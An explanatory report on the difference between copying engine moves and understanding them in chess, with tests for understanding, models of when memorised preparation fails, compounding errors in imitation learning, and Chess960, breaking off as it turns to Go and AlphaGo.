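# Copying and understanding when experts learn from game engines

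## What engines show players, and how copying differs from understanding

Game engines are computer programs that choose and score moves in games such as chess and Go, and the best of them play far better than any human. Professionals in both games train with these programs by checking their own moves against the program's and, before a contest, by studying and memorising lines of play, which chess players call preparation. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The gap between chess engines and humans is now so wide that the organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship retired the event in 2024. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) reports that they did so because building stronger engines no longer had any research value.

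A player can learn from an engine by rote imitation or through conceptual understanding. Rote imitation means reproducing a recommended move without being able to say or use the reason for it. Conceptual understanding means grasping why the move works well enough to apply the reason in new positions and to see when it fails. Both can produce the same move, so it's often impossible to tell them apart from a game record alone. Strong players still feel the difference. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview that humans can still disagree with engines, "but we have lost the ability to explain why".

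### The move, the number and the line

An engine searches by trying candidate moves from the position on the board, then replies to each, then replies to those. It scores every position where it stops, with higher scores better for White. It then works backwards, keeping the continuation with the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move. This procedure is called minimax. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes Stockfish 18 as the strongest chess engine. Stockfish 18 uses a neural network to score millions of positions a second.

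What reaches the player is a recommended move, an evaluation and a principal variation. The evaluation is the engine's number for how good the position is, assuming strong play by both sides. Chess engines give it in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, with a plus sign when White stands better. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides that the engine expects. The chess site Lichess converts evaluations into winning chances with the formula

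win chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)),

so that an edge of one pawn comes to about 59 percent and an edge of three pawns to about 75 percent. Given enough search time, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) treats both the number and the line as an oracle. For a learner, then, the output is as good as correct. The difficulty lies in what is missing from it.

Some of the gaps follow from how minimax works. The evaluation comes from the position at the end of a line of best play, perhaps a dozen moves ahead, and a player who leaves that line on move three never reaches that position. The line also includes only the moves that the search judged best for each side. If a threat is so strong that the opponent must avoid it, the line never shows it being carried out, so a player studying the line doesn't see it.

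### One position

A puzzle from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*, which Cui and colleagues used in an experiment, makes this concrete. Black has a king on e8, a queen on d7, a knight on d5 and a pawn on e7. White's queen can capture the knight, and a white knight stands one jump away from c7. Stockfish's move is Qxd5: queen takes knight, although the black queen protects it. (In chess notation Q is a queen, R a rook, N a knight, x a capture and + a check.) The engine lines look like this:

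| White plays | Black replies | White answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Qxd5 | 1...Qxd5 | 2.Nc7+ |
| 1.Qxd5 | 1...e6 | 2.Qxd7+ |
| 1.Qxd5 | 1...Rd8 | 2.Qxd7+ |

In the top row, White gives up the queen and then attacks the king and queen at once with the knight, which is called a fork. The king has to move, the knight takes the queen, and White is left a knight ahead. In the other two rows, the players trade queens and White keeps the extra knight. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the evaluation would be about +300 on an otherwise level board.

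All of that is accurate, but it doesn't explain the purpose of the move. Black's queen on d7 and knight on d5 both guard c7, so Black could capture White's knight if it went there immediately. Qxd5 removes Black's knight and, if the queen recaptures, draws her to d5, where White's knight can fork her from c7. A player has to work this out from the board. This may be harder than the table suggests, because a principal variation is a single row. If the engine ranked 1...e6 as Black's best defence, the player would see a queen trade but not the fork that justifies the sacrifice.

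The single row also leaves out the replies that a human would worry about. To measure the effect of this, Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students 30 of Chandler's puzzles, some with no help, some with the book's own solution and some with a description that the language model o3 had written from Stockfish's lines. The score was the winning chance in the final position, and perfect play earned 0.722. When the opponent always gave the engine's top reply, the students averaged 0.452 without help, 0.573 with the book and 0.604 with o3's text. The researchers then scored the students against the most damaging of up to three replies, and the averages were 0.531 with the book and 0.513 with o3's text. Individual scores varied by about 0.12 around these averages, so neither difference between the book and o3's text means much by itself. The result was clearer when o3 solved the puzzles using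 its own descriptions. It scored a perfect 0.722 on the main line, but 0.619 once other replies counted. A description can therefore convey the main line in full and still leave its reader unprepared for other replies.

The move also works only under certain conditions. If Black's e-pawn were on e6 instead of e7 and nothing else changed, the best move, Qxd5, would become a blunder. The pawn would recapture, winning the queen for a knight and letting the black queen stay at home to guard c7. An engine can score the changed position in a second, but someone has to think of the change first.

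Press and Golubev give an example from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Anand, in which Anand pushed a pawn to d4 and Stockfish's first choice was to push a pawn to c4. In such a case, the engine shows the player only a move and a somewhat better evaluation. Strong players call a recommendation a computer move when they do not readily see its purpose. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, points out that the evaluation also does not show which elements of the position produce it, and tries to identify them by removing the pieces in turn and measuring how much the evaluation changes. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucinations on the Board* that even elite grandmasters spend hours turning engine play into explanations and practical plans.

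One more omission concerns difficulty. Two positions can both score +80 when one of them plays itself and the other needs eight perfect moves in a row. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, put a measure on this. He took the gap Δ between the evaluations of the best and second-best move and assumed that a player finds the best one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

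where Δ₀ stands for how coarse the player's judgement is: 100 centipawns for a beginner, 50 for an intermediate player, 10 for an expert. With a gap of half a pawn, a beginner finds the right move 62 percent of the time and an expert 99 percent. Over eight such half-moves (single moves by one side) the beginner gets everything right about 2 percent of the time and the expert about 95 percent. Barthelemy adds up the uncertainty along the principal variation in bits, so that eight half-moves can cost at most eight, and takes four bits as roughly what a person can manage. In about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship the beginner's average lay between six and seven. Experts mostly stayed below four, except where the evaluation was close to zero, and about 64 percent of all positions were within one pawn of level. No beginner sat down to play these positions. The figures follow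 from an assumed formula and rough values of Δ₀, so they are better evidence that equal evaluations differ in difficulty than of how much any real player would struggle.

### Rules with and without reasons

Psychologists distinguished copying from understanding long before game engines existed. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, taught children to find the area of a rectangle and then gave them a parallelogram. *Activity-Based Approach to the Teaching and Psychology of Insightful Problem Solving* retells the case of one girl who tried the rectangle method and saw that it fitted only the middle of the figure, because the two ends slanted. She cut the triangular end off one side and added it to the other, which made a rectangle. A child who has memorised "base times height" gets the same area, but the girl knows what the rule depends on, so she could notice if a figure's ends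 did not match.

In 1976 the British psychologist Richard Skemp, writing for mathematics teachers, distinguished instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons", from relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. He saw advantages in the instrumental kind. As *Removing opportunities to calculate improves students’ performance on subsequent word problems* summarises him, it is usually easier to acquire, its rewards come sooner and are more obvious, and it produces answers faster. However, it does not adapt well to new tasks. A chess professional with a game in two hours has good reason to want the quick kind, which helps explain why so much study with engines is memorising.

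The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki applied the distinction to experts. Routine experts are highly proficient within a narrow range. *Adaptive Expertise in Continuing Pharmacy Professional Development* gives the example of a fast-food worker who performs a fixed sequence quickly and accurately but may not be able to explain any step of it. Adaptive experts understand why a method works, vary it when they need to, and invent another when no known method will do. So neither skill nor a high rating shows which kind of learner someone is. More invention isn't always better, though. Later writers, reviewed in *Combining adaptive expertise and (critically) reflective practice*, describe a middle course between forcing new problems into old solutions and working out again what one could have remembered. A grandmaster who refused to memorise any openings would make the second mistake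 and lose time during games.

Alison Hills's account of understanding is the most helpful one here. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (Bodlović and Kudlek, 2024) explains it with a moral example. John may know that stealing is wrong because Theresa, a reliable judge, told him so. Her word justifies his belief, but it isn't what makes stealing wrong, so he does not yet know why it is wrong. If she adds that stealing violates the right to property, he knows the reason, but on Hills's view he may still not understand why stealing is wrong. Understanding "p because q" requires a set of abilities that Hills calls cognitive control. John must be able to put the reason (q) in his own words, draw the conclusion (p) from it, and find the reason when given the conclusion. Above all, he must be able to reason correctly about similar cases in which the reason or the conclusion has changed a little, such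 as whether failing to repay a loan is wrong for the same reason or a different one.

A chess player who plays Qxd5 because Stockfish recommends it, without assessing the move, is deferring to the engine. If a coach adds "because of the fork on c7", the player also knows the reason for the move. Whether the player understands the move depends on being able to tell if it still works when the position changes, for example when the pawn is on e6.

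Ernest Sosa disagrees. He holds that understanding why is simply an amount of knowing why. The more truths of the form "p because of q" a person knows, the deeper or broader their understanding, and in practical matters they can learn these truths by deferring to others. On that view, a player could come to understand an opening entirely through explanations accepted on trust. *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* argues that this fits poorly with Sosa's claim that first-hand insight gives a superior understanding in questions of value. If understanding is only more propositions of the same sort, it is hard to see what insight adds. The dispute matters less for games than it seems, because someone who had absorbed enough truths about c7, including those about what happens with a pawn on e6, would pass the same tests as someone with the abilities Hills describes. The practical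 objection to Sosa's route is that a player would have to learn too many truths.

Another objection is that having the abilities is not enough for understanding. In one of Hills's own examples, a student reads that Napoleon was tactically astute and concludes that he was a great leader. A trusted teacher denies this purely out of dislike, and the student ignores the teacher. Hills says that the student still understands. *The rational dimension of understanding* disagrees, because the teacher's word was, as far as the student could tell, good evidence against the explanation. Similarly, a player who holds on to a correct idea after a reliable coach has rejected it is arguably not entitled to be so sure of it.

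Bodlović and Kudlek also describe an astrologer who can work out, quite consistently, what John's love life would look like if he had been born a Leo. The astrologer has these reasoning abilities even though the theory is false. Some philosophers are willing to call that understanding. It would be a poor standard for chess, where an engine can check whether a player's answers to what-if questions are correct, a check that ethics lacks.

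### Five tests

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that people test for understanding, even when results are public, because a track record is a poor guide to how someone will do in new conditions. Two people with identical records can organise the subject differently in their minds, and the difference shows only when they meet something unfamiliar. People therefore test for it by asking for the principle, posing a counterfactual or setting a hard case. The accounts above suggest five such tests for someone who has studied a move with an engine.

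The most direct test is to give the learner an unfamiliar position, with the engine switched off, and ask for a move. This transfer test measures the adaptability that Skemp thought instrumental understanding lacked. After the Qxd5 puzzle, a suitable position would have different pieces on different squares, but two defenders would again prevent a fork. The weakness of the test is that players can find a good move without understanding the idea behind it. A strong player who checks every capture will find the sacrifice without any idea of removing guards, and others have memorised so many positions that they already know the examiner's. Failure is ambiguous too, because a player can know all about forks and still miss this one. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) describes a similar failure in students who know a good deal about learning strategies but do not recognise when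 a problem calls for that knowledge. It connects this with what Alfred North Whitehead called inert ideas.

Changing one feature of a familiar position is a better test of understanding, because relying on memory now leads to mistakes. If the pawn is moved from e7 to e6, a player who remembers only the original position and the move will play Qxd5 and lose a queen. Philosophers of science have long treated the ability to answer what-if questions as a mark of understanding. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes a person without understanding as unable to answer a wide range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

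Press and Golubev built a version of this for explanations that language models produce. For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish played on after the best move and after a weaker one, producing one set of boards where the advantage was kept and another where it was lost. A third set, the "nearby negatives", began with the best move and went wrong only later, so its boards looked much like the good ones. An explanation had to hold on the good boards and fail on both kinds of bad ones, and its score was the worst of the three results. Anthropic's model Fable 5, asked directly for general chess ideas, averaged 3.1 percent. One of its proposals amounted to White having a queen on d1 and Black a queen on a5, which fitted every example the model had seen but also held on every nearby negative. When the researchers had the model propose ideas and test them against 200,000 positions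 first, the average rose to 29.6 percent.

The learner in this design can also be a person, and the three-way scoring deals with an obvious trick. A person who suspects that the examiner always changes something important can answer "the move no longer works" every time, so some of the changes have to be irrelevant, such as a change to a rook's pawn on the far side of the board. Even then, the test can miss a lack of understanding, because a player who calculates well may solve the changed position from scratch.

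Asking players to explain a move can fail those who understand it and pass those who don't. People can act on reasons that they cannot put into words. Queloz and Beckmann allow that a mental model may stay tacit, as a settled pattern in what someone notices and infers. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* offers indirect evidence for such wordless skill. In an easy condition, with full information about a small dynamic system, participants predicted and controlled the system better than they explained it. The explanation task was to pick which input had caused a result, and participants leaned slightly towards the most recent one. The evidence is indirect because picking out a cause is easier than finding words for it. Still, a grandmaster who says only that a move "feels right" should not automatically fail the test.

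The opposite error is to invent a fluent explanation afterwards. Language models provide clear examples, because researchers can check each claim they write. Hebbar and colleagues showed six models a position and a move and asked them to explain the move as an instructor would. One sample commentary earned 4.9 out of 5 from an automatic judge, although two of its three factual claims were false. Without access to an engine, GPT-5.4 missed most of the mistakes it had to comment on, scoring 12.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines catching bad moves with not flagging good ones. With chess tools, including an engine, it scored 97.6. A commentator who justifies blunders as readily as good moves has not found the reason for either. Cui and colleagues point out that o3's description of the Qxd5 puzzle called the captured knight a pawn. The description also said that White comes out "a full queen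 ahead" after 1...Rd8, which looks wrong too, since the rook on d8 takes back.

Human experts do not reliably prefer explanations with higher transfer scores, so an examiner who marks explanations by how convincing they sound is not measuring transfer. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to compare pairs of explanations for why one side stood better. The players preferred the one with the higher transfer score in 60.8 percent of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 49.8 to 71.5. That range includes 50 percent, so the result is consistent with chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63 percent of the time.

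Another test is to refute a tempting alternative. In the puzzle, the tempting move is 1.Nc7+ at once. A player who understands the sacrifice can explain that the queen or the knight would capture on c7, so one guard has to be removed and the other has to move. The test suits chess because a move is good relative to the others available. Press and Golubev define an explanation as what becomes true after one move and not after its rival. They take the rival from near the engine's second choice, but the move that tempts a human may be much lower on the list, or absent because the engine discards it immediately. Players can also memorise refutations easily, since preparation files are full of them and "1.Nc7+ Qxc7" is no harder to learn than "1.Qxd5".

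The last test is to ask when the move would be wrong. The learner must come up with the change to the position, such as a pawn on e6, a rook on c8 that guards c7, or a king on g8 where the knight gives no check. *Fostering Formal Commutativity Knowledge with Approximate Arithmetic* adopts an account from mathematics education in which conceptual knowledge includes knowing under which conditions a procedure works. A child can calculate correctly without knowing this. This test is probably the most demanding of the five, and the easiest to bluff with generalities. "Unless Black has some tactical resource" could be said of any move, so an examiner should insist on a specific position and then have the engine score it. No player can list every exception, though, so an incomplete answer proves little. A player with a good tacit sense of danger may also avoid the sacrifice whenever it fails, yet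 be unable to name a single condition in advance.

These tests have different weaknesses, so results on several are more informative than a high score on one. Someone who explains the fork well but still plays Qxd5 when the pawn is on e6 has only memorized the explanation. A player who gets every altered position right but can't explain why probably has a working model, though fast calculation could produce the same results. Time pressure, or positions too deep to calculate, would help distinguish the two.

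### Partial understanding

Most learners will pass some of this and fail the rest. One player remembers only that Qxd5 is the move in this diagram. Another can also play the fork that follows. A stronger player sees why c7 was unavailable a move earlier, and a still stronger one knows that the tactic fails if there is a pawn on e6. Picking one of these steps as the start of understanding would be arbitrary. Recent philosophers mostly agree that understanding comes in degrees, and *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) builds a formal logic for stating that one person understands better than another why something is true.

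Queloz and Beckmann illustrate degrees of understanding with astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions very precisely but could not predict where they would go. Johannes Kepler found the pattern in Brahe's records and could use it to make predictions, but he could not explain it. Isaac Newton explained it with laws that also covered moons and comets. A player who has memorised a file of engine moves is in Brahe's position. A player who has noticed that the engine keeps advancing the rook's pawn in a certain structure, and can guess when it will do so again, is in a position like Kepler's, even without knowing why the engine does it. A test that accepted only full explanations would miss this real progress.

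They also offer a way of stating the difference in terms of memory. Let D be a body of data, here a list of positions with the right move for each, and let L(D) be the length of the shortest record that simply stores the list. Let M be a model, such as the idea of removing the guards of a forking square. L(M) is the cost of storing the idea, and L(D|M) is the cost of storing whatever the idea fails to predict. The model compresses the data when

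L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

A player who learns purely by rote has no model and must memorize every position separately. A player with partial understanding has an idea that covers many of the positions and memorizes only the exceptions, which become fewer as the idea improves. The idea is most useful in positions the player hasn't prepared, where memorized moves don't help. Queloz and Beckmann do not go so far as to say that compression is understanding. A stenographer could rewrite Brahe's catalogue in shorthand without learning anything about the planets, and a player who finds a mnemonic for twenty moves of opening theory likewise has less to memorize but understands the moves no better.

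## Why copied moves fail when preparation runs out

A player who has memorised an engine's moves can play like the engine as long as the game follows the memorised lines. Sooner or later the opponent makes a reply the player hasn't studied, or the line ends and the player has to find moves without help. Memorising more lines helps against surprise replies, but it helps much less when a player reaches the end of a line with a good engine evaluation and can't find the moves to exploit the position.

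### When the opponent leaves the file

Suppose that each time the opponent moves, there is an 80 percent chance that the player has memorised an answer, and that these chances are independent. After n replies the player is still in preparation with probability 0.8^n. On average, four replies go by before an unknown one. Better coverage helps, but the chances still shrink with every move:

| Chance of knowing each reply | Still in preparation after five replies | After ten replies |
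|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

The file also grows quickly. If the opponent has three reasonable replies at every turn, covering all of them for five turns means learning 243 lines, and covering ten turns means learning 59,049. The real number is smaller because different move orders often lead to the same position, but nobody memorises on that scale for every opening.

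In real games, the chance of staying in preparation can be higher or lower than the table shows. It can be higher because known replies tend to come in runs, since a player who has studied a popular line usually knows several of its moves. It can be lower because opponents don't choose their replies at random. They can also use engines at home to look for moves that are sound but rare. A player who has learned answers to the replies that make up 80 percent of past games is badly placed against someone who has prepared one of the others.

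Something like this happened in the third game of the 2026 world championship match, which Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 3* (2026) describes move by move. The champion, Gukesh D, playing Black, chose a rare fifth move in the Berlin Defence opening, departing from his play in game one. The challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, thought for about four minutes. Gukesh played another uncommon move on move eight, and Sindarov took about seven minutes to reply, then thought for a long time again on the next move. Gukesh did not stop to think until move 16, when he spent eleven minutes, declined a pawn that was very risky to take, and traded queens into an endgame that was slightly better for White. Sindarov later ran into severe time trouble, and the game ended in a draw.

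The time each player spent on his moves shows only roughly where his preparation ended, because a player may also pause to recall a line or to choose between two that he knows. The reporter concluded that Sindarov was surprised. Sindarov lost time because of the surprise, but he still found good moves and even got the better endgame. A player who had only copied moves would have had much less idea of what to look for in the same amount of time.

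Finding surprises is a large part of a top player's work. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, said in *Carlsen On Lack Of Motivation, Classical Chess, New WC Formats & Family Life* (2023) that he was "quite fed up with all the preparation", and that he found it frustrating to need new ideas every time just to get a game. His complaint suggests how far a memorised file has to go before it gives one top player any advantage over another, but it was about the workload and isn't evidence that he or anyone else misplayed a good position.

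### What a move is worth to the person who plays it

A copied move can also fail when the opponent does nothing unexpected, because the player may not find the right moves to follow it. For a move m, V_best(m) is the player's expected score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) if the player follows m with perfect moves. V_own(m) is the expected score against the same opponent if the player follows m with the moves he or she would really find. An engine's evaluation is much closer to V_best because it comes from a line of strong play, but the player's tournament results depend on V_own.

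An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Move A scores 0.75 if the player finds five exact follow-up moves, and 0.20 otherwise. Move B scores 0.55 whatever happens next. If the player finds each follow-up with probability p, independently of the others, then

V_own(A) = 0.20 + 0.55 × p^5.

A player who finds each follow-up 70 percent of the time finds all five only 17 percent of the time. This player expects 0.29 from A and nearly twice that from B. A player who finds each follow-up 95 percent of the time expects 0.63 from A and should choose it. An engine would recommend A to both players. The two options are equally good for a player who finds each follow-up about 91 percent of the time, which is hard to do when the position is unfamiliar and the moves must be exact.

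This comparison depends on whether the player finds each follow-up independently. Suppose instead that all five belong to one plan, which the player has a 70 percent chance of grasping. A player who grasps it finds all five moves, and one who doesn't finds none. Each move still has a 70 percent chance of being found, but A is now worth 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.585, which is more than B. Conceptual understanding therefore helps partly by letting a player find all the follow-ups from one idea, rather than having to guess each of the five correctly.

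The example is invented, but research on cheating comes close to measuring V_own. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two copies of Stockfish to a rating of 1500, roughly a human who is past the beginner stage, and had them play each other. A third copy, at a strength well above the world champion's, supplied White with a few moves. After each of these, White went back to playing at 1500. To value an intervention, Keren compared the final score when White plays the strong move with the final score when White plays the weak one, with weak play by both sides afterwards. Each average below comes from a million games:

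| Engine moves supplied to White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One, at a random moment | 0.51 |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One, well timed | 0.705 |
| Two, well timed | 0.82 |

An engine move given at a random point in the game adds almost nothing to a 1500 player's score. This must be partly because the player would often have found a move about as good, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of failing to follow up. The well-timed moves are harder to reconcile with a general claim that copied moves fail. One borrowed move raised the average score by almost 0.2, because some advantages are easy enough for a weak player to keep. But the helper, not White, chose when to use it, based on estimates of how the game would go at White's own level.

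A simpler version of the helper intervened whenever the engine's move beat White's by a fixed margin in expected score, and White scored 0.656 with a single intervention. The better rule estimated how intervening would affect the final result and compared that with the value of waiting for another chance. For both rules, Keren first refitted the evaluations to the actual results of games between the 1500 players, which worked substantially better than using Stockfish's own estimates. This is fairly direct evidence that an engine's evaluations need adjusting before they apply to weaker players.

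The expected score needs a further adjustment for human players. Keren measured what people rated about 1500 on Lichess scored in games against each other after White reached a given advantage. From positions with an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, Stockfish set to 1500 averaged 0.81 and the humans averaged 0.64. At move 15, Stockfish averaged 0.67 and the humans 0.58. Keren puts the overall gap at about 0.08 and attributes it to calculation errors and time pressure. The size of the gap is uncertain because a 1500 rating on Lichess and a 1500 setting in Stockfish may not mean the same strength.

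Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a pawn of level. He compared White's results in them with what the players' ratings predicted, using 16.1 million occurrences of these positions in Lichess games from October 2025. In many positions, one side did better than the ratings predicted. The typical gap was small, about two percentage points of White's score, but it was stable across players. When Park divided the accounts into two separate groups, the gaps in one group predicted the gaps in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 full carry-over. In 71 positions, the gap was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, about the effect of a fifty-point rating difference. Some of these were sharp gambits, and others were quiet positions with no obvious tactics.

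In the lopsided positions, the side that tended to do worse took 4.2 seconds over its move and the side that tended to do better took 2.5, compared with 3.2 in similar balanced positions. These positions may be harder for one side to play. Park points out that the favoured side may also be quicker than normal because it is replying from home preparation while the opponent has to think. His data can't separate these explanations, and both may well be true. Most of the games were blitz, so it is unclear how much of this applies to slow tournament chess.

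Strong humans already allow for V_own to some extent when they judge a move. When Hebbar and colleagues scored chess commentary against an engine, they left out 60 of their 325 positions because the move played there reduced the winning chance by 10 to 20 percentage points. Human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for good practical reasons. In the invented example, most players are right to prefer B to A, even though B gives up 20 points in theory.

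An engine could make this allowance itself. Barthelemy argues that engine evaluations should be adapted for less-skilled players, and cites *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, a 2024 paper by Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues on chess programs suited to weaker partners. In this report's terms, such a program would rank moves by V_own, which would require a model of its partner's mistakes.

### How copying errors grow in machines

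Machine learning programs trained to copy experts have a version of the same problem. In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction task. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this is a mistake because the program's own actions influence which situations it meets next. An early error can lead it into a situation that the recordings don't cover, and errors then compound.

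The worst case is easy to work out. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at any one step, measured in situations that the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with probability about ε. After it the program may be in unknown territory and go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as

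T × ε × T = T²ε,

where independent mistakes would give only Tε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for one such case, a sequence task in which the program has to predict each output from the one before. With an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and about 29 over 100. Independent errors would have produced 0.1 and 1.

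In one experiment, a program learned to steer in a kart-racing video game from a human's laps on a track with no barriers. More laps didn't improve its steering, because the laps were all alike and the human was never about to fall off. In another experiment, a program learned to play a Super Mario game by copying a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copier sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do that close. Engine lines leave a chess player with the same gap, because they contain few examples of getting out of the kind of trouble that an engine doesn't get into.

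Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it drives, and the researchers record the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken, and the program retrains on the old and new examples together. After 15 rounds of this, the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to the learner, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that task, a wrong letter affects only a small part of what the program sees next.

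How far this kind of training helps depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound on the extra loss is then uTε, with ε now measured in the situations that the program itself reaches. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². Chess has positions of both kinds. Move A in the example above led to the second kind, where a single miss dropped the score from 0.75 to 0.20. If each miss had lowered the score by only a fifth of that difference, the 70 percent player's expected score from A would have been 0.585, and A would have been a good choice.

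Foster, Block and Misra later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain copying can avoid quadratic growth in errors if the program is trained with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert is also consistent and the program uses one rule at every step, errors grow only in proportion to T, the same rate as DAgger achieves when mistakes are easy to repair. If the program learns a separate rule for each step, errors can still grow with the square of T. The difference is loosely like that between a player who has an idea and one who has a numbered list of moves, although using one rule throughout is a long way short of understanding it.

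This more hopeful result also assumes that the program is capable of representing the expert exactly. A human who copies Stockfish is not.

Compounding errors may be a fairly mild problem in chess. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that compounding looks more benign when a program chooses among separate options, as a chess player does, than when it controls something continuous, such as a robot arm. For continuous control, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the robotics tests of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), however, compounding played a significant role when the robot had just 100 demonstrations to learn from, and a smaller one with more data. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that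 DAgger's guarantees rest on assumptions and don't promise good results from limited data.

The analogy with human players is useful mainly for suggesting how to study. Studying only the engine's games is like training a learner only on the expert's demonstrations. Players do something close to DAgger when they run their own games through the engine and learn what it would have done in the positions they actually reached.

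The comparison between the kart and a chess player has several limits. The kart leaves the familiar part of the track through its own errors, whereas a chess player often leaves preparation because an opponent has planned it. The theory doesn't include an opponent who looks for gaps in the training data. A person can also usually recognise a new position and slow down to calculate, as Sindarov did, but plain behaviour cloning has no such fallback. Some later robot systems ask a human for help in novel or risky situations, but tournament rules forbid chess players from doing so.

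The simplest versions of the theory also penalise every disagreement with the expert as a mistake, but a player who can't find the follow-ups to move A is better off disagreeing with the engine.

The machine result is evidence that reliable performance does not always require understanding. DAgger supplies the right action for each situation but never a reason, and the kart stays on the track. Enough practice on one's own mistakes can evidently replace explanations, at least in a narrow task with an expert available to label thousands of examples. A human player has far fewer games to learn from and meets a much wider range of positions. Reasons are valuable to people partly because they make up for this shortage of examples.

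### Chess with a shuffled start

Chess960, which organisers now also promote as Freestyle Chess, makes most of a player's opening preparation unusable. A random draw decides the order of the pieces on the back rank, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights. The king and rooks can fill the last three squares in only one way, so there are 960 starting positions. A player who memorised openings for ten of them would have about a 1 percent chance of getting one of those ten.

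Players still prepare for Freestyle chess. Carlsen told Firstpost that most of this preparation now relies on engine games, and that it will get easier as grandmasters play more games in the format. But players have much less to remember, and at least one player's results have not suffered. World Chess reports that Carlsen scored nine out of nine in a Freestyle event, where he beat Vincent Keymer, who had held an equal position for most of their match but then ran short of time.

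Nine wins by the strongest player of his generation rule out the idea that his strength in ordinary chess comes mainly from remembered openings, but they are weak evidence about other players. A better test would compare many players across the two formats to see whether results drop most for those who prepare most when the pieces are shuffled. Even then, a drop would be hard to interpret, because shuffling removes both memorised moves and the familiar pawn structures in which players have learned their ideas. A player who really understood ordinary openings, but only those, would also do worse.

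Chess960 is more useful for separating the two mechanisms. Neither player has much prepared analysis, so differences in coverage mostly disappear, but players still have to know how to follow up a good position. An earlier study by Barthelemy fits this. According to Park's summary, it found that the engine's evaluation of a Chess960 starting position is only weakly related to how much mental work the position demands, and that one side can face more of that work than the other. Barthelemy checked his measure of mental work against human thinking times, but not against game results.

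### The case for memorising

Memorising can still help. Suppose the 70 percent player has memorised follow-ups to move A that cover 80 percent of the opponent's replies. The player makes the right move every time until the opponent plays a reply outside the memorised lines. After that, the game never returns to them, and the player finds each remaining move 70 percent of the time. The chance of getting all five moves right rises from 17 to 55 percent. Rote learning alone therefore raises the value of A from 0.29 to 0.50, though B is still slightly better at 0.55. With 90 percent coverage, A is worth 0.61, and the player should choose it even without understanding it.

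Memorising also saves effort in the opening, which was the hardest phase on Barthelemy's measure for players at every level in the games he analysed. For experts, the difficulty then fell quickly as the middlegame began. A professional who has memorised the opening has more time and energy for positions in which skill counts. Gukesh played 15 moves without a long think while his opponent used up the clock. He reached a slightly worse endgame with a lot more time, and the game was drawn, so it's hard to say that he chose badly.

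Memorising a line can also help in the longer term, because it gives a learner correct examples to think about, and it is easier to ask why a move works once one knows that it does. The result of Foster and colleagues offers some support from machines, in that recordings of an expert can be enough for a learner that extracts a general rule from them. Human players may not extract the rule, though, and winning with the memorised moves gives them little incentive to try. Players can test whether they have done so by taking a line from the file, picking a plausible reply that the engine ranked third or fourth, and trying to answer it before looking. A gap found through this small transfer test does much less harm than one found when an opponent plays the same reply in a tournament.

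## What professional Go players learned from AI

Professional Go players went from having no engine worth learning from to having a superhuman one in about two years, so their games form a natural experiment on what experts learn from such a program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Professionals could study the moves AlphaGo had played, but DeepMind did not release the program, so they had to guess the purpose of those moves and how AlphaGo would have answered other replies.

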